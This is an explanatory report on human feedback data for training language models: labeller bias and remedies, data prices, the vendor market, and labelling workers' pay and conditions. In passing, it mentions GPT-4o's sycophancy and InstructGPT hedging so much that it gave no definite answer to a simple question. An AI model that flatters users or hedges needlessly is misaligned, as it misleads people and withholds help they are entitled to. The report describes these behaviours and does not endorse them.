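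The AI-written summaries in the second study kept more of the essential keywords than the human ones (40% against 31%), but they were also much more alike. For demonstrations, then, the main harm may be that a developer pays for human writing and ends up distilling a model it didn't choose. For comparisons the harm could be greater. If three of ten labellers paste in the same chatbot's verdict, one opinion is counted three times, and hiring more labellers doesn't change the share who do this. However, both studies looked at writing tasks, and a labeller who only has to click on the better answer has less to gain from asking a chatbot.

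Some crowdworkers still submit AI-written answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had paid crowdworkers for written answers said they had noticed AI-written ones. The real figure may be higher, since there is no reliable way to detect them. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill it in. Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (September 2026) that multiple contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI in that work.

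### Whose preferences the model learns

When OpenAI tested InstructGPT's reward models on preferences from labellers whose data had not been used in training, accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points. This suggests that the models had learned something more general than a few individuals' habits.

But the labellers in this test all belonged to one team. OpenAI had picked them with a screening test that scored them partly on how often they agreed with its researchers, so it had selected for some of the shared taste it later measured. They were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and more than 96% of the data was in English. A separate group, hired from the same vendors without the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. That is reassuring, but it is an easier test, because InstructGPT followed instructions so much better than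 GPT-3 that people with quite different tastes could agree on it.

Ouyang and colleagues don't claim to have captured human preferences in general. They note that their instructions shaped the labels, and that the prompts came from customers OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list that began with its employees.

Differences are easier to find among a broader group of people discussing more contentious subjects. The PRISM participants discussed topics such as abortion and religion as well as recipes and travel. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among those in the United States. Some of this may be chance, because rankings also varied a good deal between random groups of 100 people. The finding that no model suited everyone is firmer. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being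 a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels of participants choosing one model for the whole US sample. Larger representative panels generally made better choices than smaller ones, so adding people does help when they represent the population. Panels of 100 men made worse choices for the whole sample than representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white participants seemed to make better choices for the whole sample but worse ones for its non-white members, which the average rating alone would not show.

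### What can reduce the bias

**Collecting several labels per comparison** works well against random errors. If each labeller is right 84% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 93% of the time. But if an answer has a flaw that 60% of labellers miss, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 only 2%. Even then, the extra labels show where people disagree. OpenAI mostly collected one label per comparison for InstructGPT, to save money.

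Screening can remove careless labellers, but selecting people who agree with the researchers also removes some who disagree for good reasons. Screening may not make the labels more consistent either, since OpenAI's unscreened labellers agreed with each other slightly more often than its screened team did.

Rubrics direct a grader's attention to what matters, so they should help most with flaws that people tend to overlook. But any mistake in the criteria affects the grading of every answer. Written instructions had a similar effect at OpenAI, which told InstructGPT's labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. The researchers suspect that this is why the model hedged so much. For example, it gave no definite answer when asked what happens to a pumpkin when someone fires a cannonball at it.

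**Giving labellers more time** should increase their attention, and Xing's formula suggests that this could greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Nobody seems to have measured the trade-off for RLHF. Recording how long each choice takes might also help. In a visual experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices gave almost no information about how much closer one bar was, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

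**AI help** can add bias if the model suggests the label. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 people labelled subjective material, some of them with a model's suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and pulled their labels towards the model's. As a result, the model looked much more accurate when the researchers scored it against those labels. A tool that finds sources or runs code, and leaves the verdict to the labeller, might avoid this, but the experiment didn't test one.

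**Modelling disagreement** means learning separate preferences for different people or groups instead of a single score. In the PRISM follow-up, Kirk and colleagues trained a model that adapted to each participant's earlier ratings. Participants chose its first reply 31.8% of the time, against 28.5% for the model trained on everyone's ratings together, and rated its conversations about 1.5 points higher out of 100. Most of the benefit came from the pooled ratings. However, each person had supplied only a handful of conversations, and more conversations might have helped. A simpler approach, suggested by Ouyang and colleagues, is to give more weight to labellers from a minority group when the text mainly affects that group.

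None of these methods replaces **a direct test for a suspected bias**. For example, to test whether labellers favour longer answers, a developer can pad correct answers without adding information and see how often labellers prefer the padded versions. Such a test is inexpensive, but the developer has to think of the bias first. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April 2025, but its release process had no specific test for it.

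## What does the data cost the companies that buy it?

A short comparison costs a developer a few dollars, while an expert task with a rubric can cost more than a thousand. Together, developers seem to spend several billion dollars a year with data vendors. That is more than the final training runs of the leading models cost in 2024, but much less than a leading developer's total computing budget.

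### The price of one item

A developer pays for more than the minutes a labeller spends on an item. Someone has to check the work, some of it fails the check, and the vendor keeps a share of the price:

$$\text{price}=\frac{wt(1+c)}{(1-d)(1-m)}$$

Here $w$ is the hourly pay, $t$ is the time per item in hours, and $c$ is the cost of checking as a fraction of the labeller's pay. $d$ is the fraction of items that fail the check, and $m$ is the vendor's share of the price.

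Some of these quantities have published values, but the times, checking costs and failure rates are assumptions. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry, reports that Surge AI's labelling platform paid around $30 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for lawyers, $170 for some physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of leaked financial documents, reports that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, so the table uses one third as the vendor's share.

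| | Short comparison | Expert task with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Time and hourly pay | 5 minutes at $30 | 5 hours at $100 |
| Pay for one item | $2.50 | $500 |
| With checking (20% and 30% extra) | $3.00 | $650 |
| With failed items (10% and 20%) | $3.33 | $813 |
| With the vendor's share (one third) | $5.00 | $1,219 |
| A realistic dataset | 100,000 for $500,000 | 10,000 for $12.2 million |

At $5 each, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would have cost about $7.1 million.

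The result is proportional to the time per item, which ranges from seconds to hours. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed about four seconds to choose between two video clips, which is 3 cents' worth of work at $30 an hour. Times for expert tasks also vary, and 凤凰网 describes a cut from eight hours to three and a half on one Mercor project. On the table's other assumptions, that cut would lower the price from $1,950 to $853, so vendors and buyers both have a strong reason to set tight time limits.

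The estimate for expert tasks fits what buyers report. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build reinforcement learning tasks, and several put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Especially complex software engineering tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare.

Tasks for agents often also need an environment, which is simulated software where the agent can practise. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. But a single environment can support hundreds of tasks, and a $20,000 website used for 200 tasks adds only $100 to the cost of each.

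Paying more for a good task can save money on computing. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* supposes that a model attempts each task 64 times in a training run, uses 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million, and meets the same task in five runs. That comes to $2,400 of computing, so a faulty $200 task could waste 12 times its price. (The blog post is from a vendor, which has an interest in this conclusion, and a developer's own computing may cost less than $15 per million tokens.)

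### What an AI label costs

The same token price gives a rough cost for AI feedback. Meta's comparisons average about 1,060 tokens each, including both answers and the earlier conversation. If a model reads each pair in both orders, as in Google's experiment, each label costs about 3 cents. The human label in the table costs roughly 160 times as much. Relabelling all of Meta's comparisons with a model would cost about $45,000.

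The cost gap between models and human labellers is even wider for written answers. A model produces a 300-token answer for less than half a cent, while a labeller who takes 20 minutes to write the same answer costs $20. That figure includes the same allowances for checking, failures and the vendor as the short comparison.

AI labels would cost less with cheaper models and more with a judge model that reasons at length before answering. Neither the human nor the AI label prices include the cost of checking label quality, which for AI labels usually means paying people to review a sample.

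### How a purchase works

A developer first has to find a vendor with enough suitable people. Lambert compares this to getting the newest NVIDIA chips, where it helps to know someone. Vendors give priority to influential buyers and those with large budgets, and they often discount the first batches to attract a customer. The two sides then agree on detailed instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases. Buyers who need people for mathematics or coding have to book them weeks in advance.

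Lambert's example of a fairly small contract costs about $500,000 and delivers data weekly for six weeks. The first batches are mainly for calibration. The developer checks what the labellers got wrong or misunderstood, and the vendor adjusts the work. The developer discards a larger share of these batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

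At $5 each, that contract buys 100,000 comparisons. If the batches are equal and the developer discards half of the comparisons in the first two, about 83,000 remain, and each of those has cost $6.

The schedule is tight because comparisons become less useful as the model changes. The developer has to train on each batch and supply a newer model for the next one, so its training software and tests must be ready before the first delivery. A team still fixing its software in week five will pay for comparisons of answers from a model it doesn't trust. It can't simply postpone the work, because the vendor has already scheduled its labellers. Demonstrations are easier to buy, since they don't depend on the current model's answers.

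Lambert says vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver what they had agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of data probably never contributes to a finished model, and he treats this as a normal cost of doing business.

### The vendors in late 2026

Mercor, founded in 2023 as a hiring platform, now appears to be the largest vendor by revenue. In November 2026 it announced a $750 million funding round that valued it at $20 billion, as its chief executive wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). Its annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026), and Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that it reached $3 billion by the end of October.

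Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, has nearly $1 billion in annualised revenue from AI training, as Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, report. For Surge and Scale AI, the available figures are older:

| Vendor | Reported revenue | Valuation or investment |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Over $2 billion, annualised (June 2026) | Valued at $20 billion (November 2026) |
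| Surge AI | Over $1 billion (2024) | Sought a valuation of $15 billion (July 2025) |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion, annualised | – |
| Scale AI | About $870 million (2024) | $14 billion investment from Meta (2025) |

The figures for Surge come from SiliconANGLE (2025), which cites Reuters. Turing is another established vendor. According to Barber and Denain, it now sells reinforcement learning environments as well as human labels, as do Mercor, Surge and Handshake.

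Annualised revenue figures make these vendors look bigger than they are. They are usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so for a company growing this fast they can be far above what customers paid over the year. The Information, which saw Mercor's financial documents, reports that the company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. That implies revenue of about $360 million for 2025, but Sacra estimated Mercor's annualised revenue at $760 million by the end of that year.

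The revenue is also gross, so it includes the money Mercor passes on to contractors. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day. Over a year, that would be about $1.5 billion, or two-thirds of $2.2 billion. Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and 茄子 reports that the company expects 56% by 2030. If it reaches that margin, a smaller share of what developers pay will go to contractors.

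About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so losing one of them could badly hurt its business. Mercor wants to sell tests and training data to ordinary businesses too, and forecasts that model developers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a startup that builds copies of business software for AI agents to practise on.

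### Total spending, and how it compares with computing

*A Stargate for Data*, a blog post by willdepue, estimates that spending on data from all vendors is roughly $7 billion a year, excluding what developers spend on their own teams, but gives no method. The revenues in the table add up to about $5 billion. Two of those figures are from 2024 and the table leaves out many smaller companies, so $7 billion is plausible. The post also forecasts more than $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require 14-fold growth. Its main argument is that data is as important as computing and should therefore receive a similar share of the money.

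There is less evidence about what individual developers spend. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on reinforcement learning environments, which are only one kind of data.

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated that human data cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing for final training runs in 2024. They compared the estimated total revenue of data vendors, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, with the computing cost of the final training runs for leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1. Counting other computing as well would lower the ratio and could reverse the result.

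This is a generous comparison for human data. The vendors' revenue includes sales to every customer, for every purpose, while the computing covers only the successful final runs of a few models. It leaves out experiments, failed runs and the cost of building data centres. (The post also says that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024. Scale and Surge alone took in almost $1.9 billion in 2024, so this would put the whole 2023 market at around $21 million, which is hard to believe. Zhu and Kang say that Mercor's growth from a tiny base drives the figure.)

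Spending on human data looks small next to total computing budgets. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. That is about seven times willdepue's estimate for the whole vendor market. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development alone, which Barber and Denain put at $19 billion, is nearly three times that estimate. So human data can cost more than a model's final training run and still be a small part of what its developer spends.

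For smaller projects, how the cost of data compares with the cost of computing depends heavily on the price per example. Zhu and Kang also consider MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model whose developers used about 140,000 examples for reinforcement learning and $500,000 of computing. If people had produced the examples at $100 each, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. But the $100 is an assumption. At $5 per example, the ratio would be 1.4, and at $1,219, the price of the expert task, it would be about 340.

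Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimate the cost of paying people to write the entire training datasets of 64 language models from scratch. Most of that text is pretraining data that developers collected without commissioning it, so the result supports an argument about what its writers deserve and can't be used to estimate labelling budgets.

### Shared vendors and secrecy

A vendor learns a good deal about the developers that buy its data. The instructions show how a developer wants its model to behave, the difficult tasks show where the model still fails, and the answers that labellers compare may come from an unreleased model.

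This became a problem for Scale's customers in 2025, when Meta invested $14 billion in Scale and hired its chief executive. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then reportedly cut ties with Scale, according to the news report *Mercor founders*. AllMind's summary of a Reuters story, *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*, attributes the departures to concern that a competitor's investment could expose customers' data. Surge gained from the departures, and Mercor's revenue quadrupled after Meta's investment, according to AllMind's *The AI startup fueling ChatGPT’s expertise is now valued at $10 billion*. Scale later sued Mercor over trade secrets.

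But moving to another vendor that also serves several rivals doesn't remove the risk. In March 2026, hackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, free software that programmers use to connect their applications to AI models. The infected versions were available for roughly 40 minutes. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data.

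The breach at Mercor may have exposed the personal details of more than 40,000 people. Developers also feared that it had exposed their labelling instructions and training methods, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Reports that the hackers obtained customers' datasets and project details were unconfirmed in early April. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and had not resumed it by July. OpenAI investigated the breach but continued its projects with Mercor.

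The breach doesn't seem to have done Mercor lasting commercial harm, since its revenue kept growing and its valuation doubled by November. Perhaps its customers had few alternatives that could supply as many experts. Buyers may also face legal risks. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that one lawsuit alleges Mercor trained customers' models on material that might belong to other companies. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

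A developer can reduce its exposure and avoid the vendor's margin by building tasks itself. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently been doing substantially more of this. A customer can also buy exclusive rights to tasks and environments to keep them from competitors. Two founders independently said that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a copy that the vendor can also sell to others.

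### What academic and open developers can afford

A research group with $10,000 can buy 2,000 comparisons at $5 each. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The same $10,000 would buy eight expert tasks, or more than 300,000 AI labels at 3 cents each, which helps explain why so many open developers choose AI labels.

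Open developers can also spend far less than large companies on synthetic data. *We aren’t running out of training data*, an older Interconnects post, contrasts big companies that spend more than $10 million on computing to generate a dataset with open developers who spend about $10 on a set of instructions. Their sets are much smaller and often reuse existing prompts.

Even with a larger grant, a university may have to wait behind a vendor's bigger customers, and it needs engineers who can use each batch before the comparisons go out of date. Non-exclusive data is cheaper, but a vendor that plans to sell the same tasks again has a good reason to refuse permission to publish them. An open project has to negotiate that permission before it buys, because without it other researchers can't reuse the data or check the work.

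## Who does the labelling, and under what conditions?

Two groups of people do most of the paid labelling. Contract workers in many countries rate answers, check facts and sort harmful text. Their pay has ranged from under $2 an hour on one Kenyan project to about $15 in the United States. Professionals such as lawyers, doctors and screenwriters set difficult tasks and write rubrics, at advertised rates of up to $400 an hour. Both groups usually work for a vendor or one of its subcontractors, not for the AI developer, and often lose the work without warning.

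### How the two workforces grew

The first group existed before chatbots. Google has long used contractors to rate search results, and social media companies hired outsourcing firms to review violent posts. Some of this work already resembled RLHF. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, quotes a rater at the outsourcing firm Telus who compares the results of two versions of Google's search algorithm side by side and judges which serves the user better.

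SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, mapped 30 companies that supply this work to big technology firms. Twenty are headquartered in the United States, but workers in poorer countries, where wages are lower, do much of the labour. Some of the companies, including Appen, Telus Digital and Sama, are outsourcing firms that hire workers to deliver a service. Others, such as Clickworker and Scale AI, run platforms where a large pool of people take tasks one at a time.

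Chatbots brought these companies more business. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, put its first 25 "super raters" to work on Google's AI products in May 2023 and was hiring up to 20 people a week by that summer, as Fraizer reports in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (2025). By January 2025 it had about 1,800 raters.

The professional workforce grew later, when developers wanted tasks that ordinary labellers couldn't write or judge. Mercor first matched overseas engineers with technology companies. It changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals to produce training data, according to Josh Dzieza's March 2026 feature for The Verge and New York Magazine.

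A weak job market made recruitment easier. In August 2025, Handshake had 16% fewer job postings than a year earlier, and each one drew 26% more applications. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off office workers, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who train models in the evenings. PYMNTS reports that by October 2026, data annotator was fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in the US, and experts made up 30% of participants on the British platform Prolific.

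Nobody has a reliable count of either group. A union organiser told Fraizer that Google alone may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers through seven to ten contractors. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, but that figure may include people who have signed up and have no work. Mercor's figure of 30,000 a week is more informative because it covers people who are working.

### The Kenyan project for OpenAI

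The best-known case of low pay concerns a filter for toxic text. In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that about three dozen people labelled the passages for sexual abuse, hate speech or violence, which many passages described in graphic detail.

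OpenAI used the labels to train a detector, which it built into ChatGPT to catch toxic text before users saw it. The detector could also remove such text from future training data. Because the Sama workers labelled text for this detector rather than writing demonstrations or comparing answers, their pay is not evidence of what OpenAI's RLHF labellers earned.

Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. Sama disputed several points:

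| | Workers' accounts and documents | Sama's account |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers had only the option of group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time |

At 250 passages a shift, a worker has just over two minutes for each one, compared with almost eight minutes at 70. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000.

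OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said this rate also covered its premises, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. Mercor passes a much larger share of its revenue, two-thirds, to its contractors, although they work from home and get no benefits.

All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Four accounts aren't enough to tell how common such harm was among the three dozen workers. Perrigo gives the harm as the reason Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. The companies describe the end of the contract differently. Sama said OpenAI had asked for some illegal images in a separate pilot project, and OpenAI called this a miscommunication. Workers said their managers had also mentioned bad publicity over Sama's work for Facebook.

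The cancellation spared the workers further exposure, but most moved to lower-paid projects without their monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that the work was how they provided for their families.

Workers elsewhere have since described similar problems. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which workers document their own conditions, people in Nairobi described taking dangerous drugs to cope with reviewing violence, and a Venezuelan worker described being paid in gift cards, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. These accounts give detail that a survey would miss, but they don't show how many workers share the experience.

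### What American workers reported in 2025

TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organises staff and contractors at Google's parent company, both campaign for data workers. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey through social media and workers' networks. They also interviewed 15 respondents for about an hour each. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) published the results on 30 September.

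Respondents worked for 28 vendors, with the largest numbers at Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

| Subject | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Pay | A median of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week |
| Waiting for tasks | 66% waited at least three hours a week; only 30% received pay when there were no tasks |
| Training | 26% received no pay for it; among independent contractors, 56% |
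| Tests to qualify for work | 53% received no pay for them |
| Standards for keeping the job | 14% found them completely clear, 50% somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear |
| Time limits | 69% had to meet them, and more than half of those said they were often too short for accurate work |
| Suspension | The vendor had suspended 31%, and 88% of those went without pay |

Unpaid waiting noticeably reduces an already low wage. A worker who earns the median pay for the median hours makes $435 a week. With three unpaid hours of waiting, that comes to $13.59 for each hour at the computer, and with eight hours, $11.76. Only 22 respondents had calculated their own effective pay, and 73% of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point.

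Independent contractors reported median pay of $20.50 an hour, compared with $14.60 for part-time employees and $21 for full-time employees. But US law doesn't guarantee contractors a minimum wage, overtime pay or compensation for injuries. In the whole sample, only 23% of workers had health insurance from their employer, and 25% relied on public assistance.

Time limits can also lead to unpaid work. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, with no pay for any extra time. On Outlier, a Scale AI platform, some tasks expire after an hour, and a worker who hasn't finished by then gets no pay. Another Outlier project gave people two hours to make a model misbehave, and anyone who failed wasn't paid.

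TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* is good evidence that these problems exist at many vendors, but weaker evidence of how common they are. Participation was voluntary and, according to the form, the results would support workers' organisations, so people with grievances had more reason to respond. Some respondents rate search results or moderate content and do no RLHF work.

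A few of the headline figures also need care. According to the summary, 87% of workers "regularly" receive tasks they lack training for. That figure seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never", even the 37% who answered "sometimes", meaning at least once a month. The share who reported it several times a week or more was 46%, which is still high.

### The dispute at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic's raters grade and rewrite answers from Google's AI products, including Gemini, so their work is much closer to RLHF than Sama's was. Generalist raters started at $16 an hour in 2025. Super raters, who usually have a master's degree or a doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. Raters hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues.

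On 21 January 2025, union members used the company's social channels to send all the raters a survey about pay and conditions. One of them was Ricardo Levario, a former teacher who had joined with the first 25 super raters. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic banned raters from using those channels during working hours. In a recording reviewed by Fraizer's magazine, The Nation, a manager told raters that they could still chat about films, books, food and pets, but that money, days off and benefits were not really appropriate.

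Levario complained to Hitachi and lost his job the following Monday. On 18 February, the union filed a federal complaint accusing GlobalLogic of illegally restricting discussions of pay and firing a worker for starting one (Fortune, 2025). GlobalLogic later fired two more people involved in the campaign. Union membership tripled after Levario's dismissal, so the firings may have helped the union recruit.

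In August 2025, more than 200 of Google's AI contractors, most of them working through firms such as GlobalLogic, lost their jobs in at least two rounds of cuts, according to Allwork.Space (2025), which cites Wired. Many of them believed the cuts were retaliation for their protests. Automation may also have been a reason. Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects* reports that internal documents seen by Wired describe efforts to automate the rating, using data that the raters had produced.

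GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google replied that the raters are Hitachi's employees and that Hitachi is responsible for their working conditions.

### What professionals earn

Advertised pay for professionals varies enormously between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's own analysis, covers 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate on 4 December 2026. It calculates the median rate on each platform and compares the highest with the lowest:

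| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

The roles in this table can be anywhere in the world, so some of the gap comes from differences between countries. But the gap remains wide among roles open to US residents, where the top platform's median for a typical kind of work is more than four times the bottom platform's. For law, medicine and finance combined, Surge advertises a median of $300 and Volga Partners $24.

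Contractors' earnings depend on their hours as well as their rate. The Star reports that Mercor's 30,000 contractors are paid a total of more than $4 million a day. That averages about $930 a week each, or a little over ten hours' work at $90 an hour, the median rate for mathematics and science roles open to US residents. Some contractors want only a few hours, and many earn less than $90 an hour, so a good number of others may work full weeks. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat an advertised rate multiplied by 40 hours as a contractor's weekly salary.

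### Working on Mercor's projects

Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers, many of them at Mercor. One, Katya (a pseudonym), had moved from journalism into marketing and found that AI had automated much of that work. An AI interviewer questioned her on camera, and Mercor then offered her a job writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. She enjoyed the work, and it paid well. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

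She later joined a nearly identical project, which also required her to find prompts that the model would fail. It allowed the same time for each task but paid $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza spoke to at Mercor had seen demands rise and pay fall as projects went on.

The largest pay cut affected about 5,000 workers who were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. Mercor ended their project in November 2025, earlier than it had told them to expect, then invited them to do the same job under a new name for $16 an hour. That was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively recruit in those states but that people already on the project could continue.

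Mercor uses software called Insightful to record what its contractors do on their computers. Mercor can deduct time that the software classes as unproductive, and after a few minutes without typing, the software prompts contractors to confirm that they are working. Vendors say they need such software to count hours accurately and to stop people using AI. But some workers turned it off and worked unpaid because they feared losing their place if they went over the target time. Someone who is paid $45 an hour for three and a half hours but works for five effectively earns $31.50 an hour.

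Tasks can arrive in the evening and run out within hours, so workers drop what they are doing to get a share. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes an exchange from Dzieza's feature in which one worker asked how long some new tasks would last and another asked whether it was safe to go to sleep.

Much of this follows from how developers buy data. A developer that finds its model weak at chemistry orders a batch of chemistry tasks, then pauses to see whether they help. It may then order more, change the instructions or switch vendors. If new instructions make each task slower, the original price no longer covers the work, so the vendor cuts pay or shortens the time allowed. Keeping a surplus of independent contractors between batches costs the vendor almost nothing, since it owes them no holiday pay, sick pay or unemployment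 benefit.

Workers seldom know which company they are working for. Managers call it "the client", and a contractor who finds out its name is not allowed to tell anyone, even colleagues. Under one Mercor agreement, people may describe their work only in general terms, such as providing expertise in some field for a leading AI laboratory. The secrecy protects the developer's plans, but it also makes it hard for someone with a year's experience to prove it to another employer. Matthew McMullen, an executive in the industry, told Dzieza that this difficulty also holds down pay.

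In the American survey, 36% of respondents believed they were training their own replacement, and 52% thought they were training AI to replace other people. A linguist whom Dzieza interviewed had written three or four rubrics a week for a year. By late 2025 the models could answer nearly every question he tried, and he was lucky to manage one rubric a week. Nobody had automated a linguist's whole job, but his questions were no longer worth buying. The project ended, and he had been out of this kind of work for five months when the feature appeared.

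### What workers and companies say in its favour

Many data workers want to keep these jobs, but with better pay and conditions. In the American survey, 34% of respondents reported a disability, and interviewees with health problems or children to look after valued being able to work from home and take breaks when they needed to. A contractor on GlobalLogic's projects had caught COVID three times in a campus job, with worse long-term symptoms each time, and moved to online work to avoid catching it again.

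Irregular work is less of a problem for people with other income. UCLA Anderson Review describes a survey of people active on several crowdwork platforms, about 60% of whom used the work to supplement another job, though the sample was not meant to be representative. Some professionals earn a lot. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month.

Mercor's spokesperson replied to Dzieza that project-based work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job. This is partly true, since contractors sign up for temporary work, but it doesn't address the complaints about pay cuts for the same task or about managers who demanded long hours on supposedly flexible projects.

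The low-paid jobs seem to pay about the local minimum wage, which is better than the dollar figures for Kenya suggest to an American reader. Sama's junior labellers in Nairobi took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour when the minimum wage for a receptionist there was $1.52. If the minimum is a figure before tax, the two were probably close, but the labellers, unlike receptionists, spent nine hours a day reading descriptions of child abuse. In Missouri, Telus paid one rater $14 an hour when the state minimum was $13.75.

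### Lawsuits and unions

Most of the American lawsuits depend on whether data workers are really independent contractors. Under California law, a company that controls how people work may have to treat them as employees, with a minimum wage, overtime and paid breaks. Workers can make this argument against vendors that set time limits, monitor workers' computers and train people for work that exists only on the vendor's own platform.

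Steve McKinney, a former worker on Scale AI's Outlier platform, brought one of these cases in San Francisco. His complaint alleged that Scale advertised $25 to $40 an hour and then reduced or withheld payments, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). Scale agreed to settle for $12.5 million, according to the law firm King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. Because a settlement produces no ruling, it remains unresolved whether such workers are employees.

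Clarkson Law Firm, which represents workers, brought a similar suit against Surge AI in May 2025, and Mercor faced three class actions in the six months before Dzieza's feature. One of them alleges that a man learned after accepting a project that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts and risked losing his account if he refused.

Workers have been less able to depend on federal agencies. Gazetteer SF reported that the Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale on 9 May 2025, the same day another former worker sued the company. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles complaints about dismissals for union activity, had too few members to decide cases for much of that year, so the GlobalLogic complaints stalled.

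The board was deciding cases again by April 2026, when it ruled that Google must bargain with a union of writers and design analysts supplied by the contractor Accenture Flex. It treated Google and Accenture as joint employers (Bloomberg Government, *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling*, 2026). Google said it would appeal (Smith, *Google Will Appeal NLRB’s Joint Employer Ruling*, 2026). The ruling doesn't cover GlobalLogic's raters, but the principle matters to them because if only the contractor has to bargain, Google can respond to a successful union by ending the contract.

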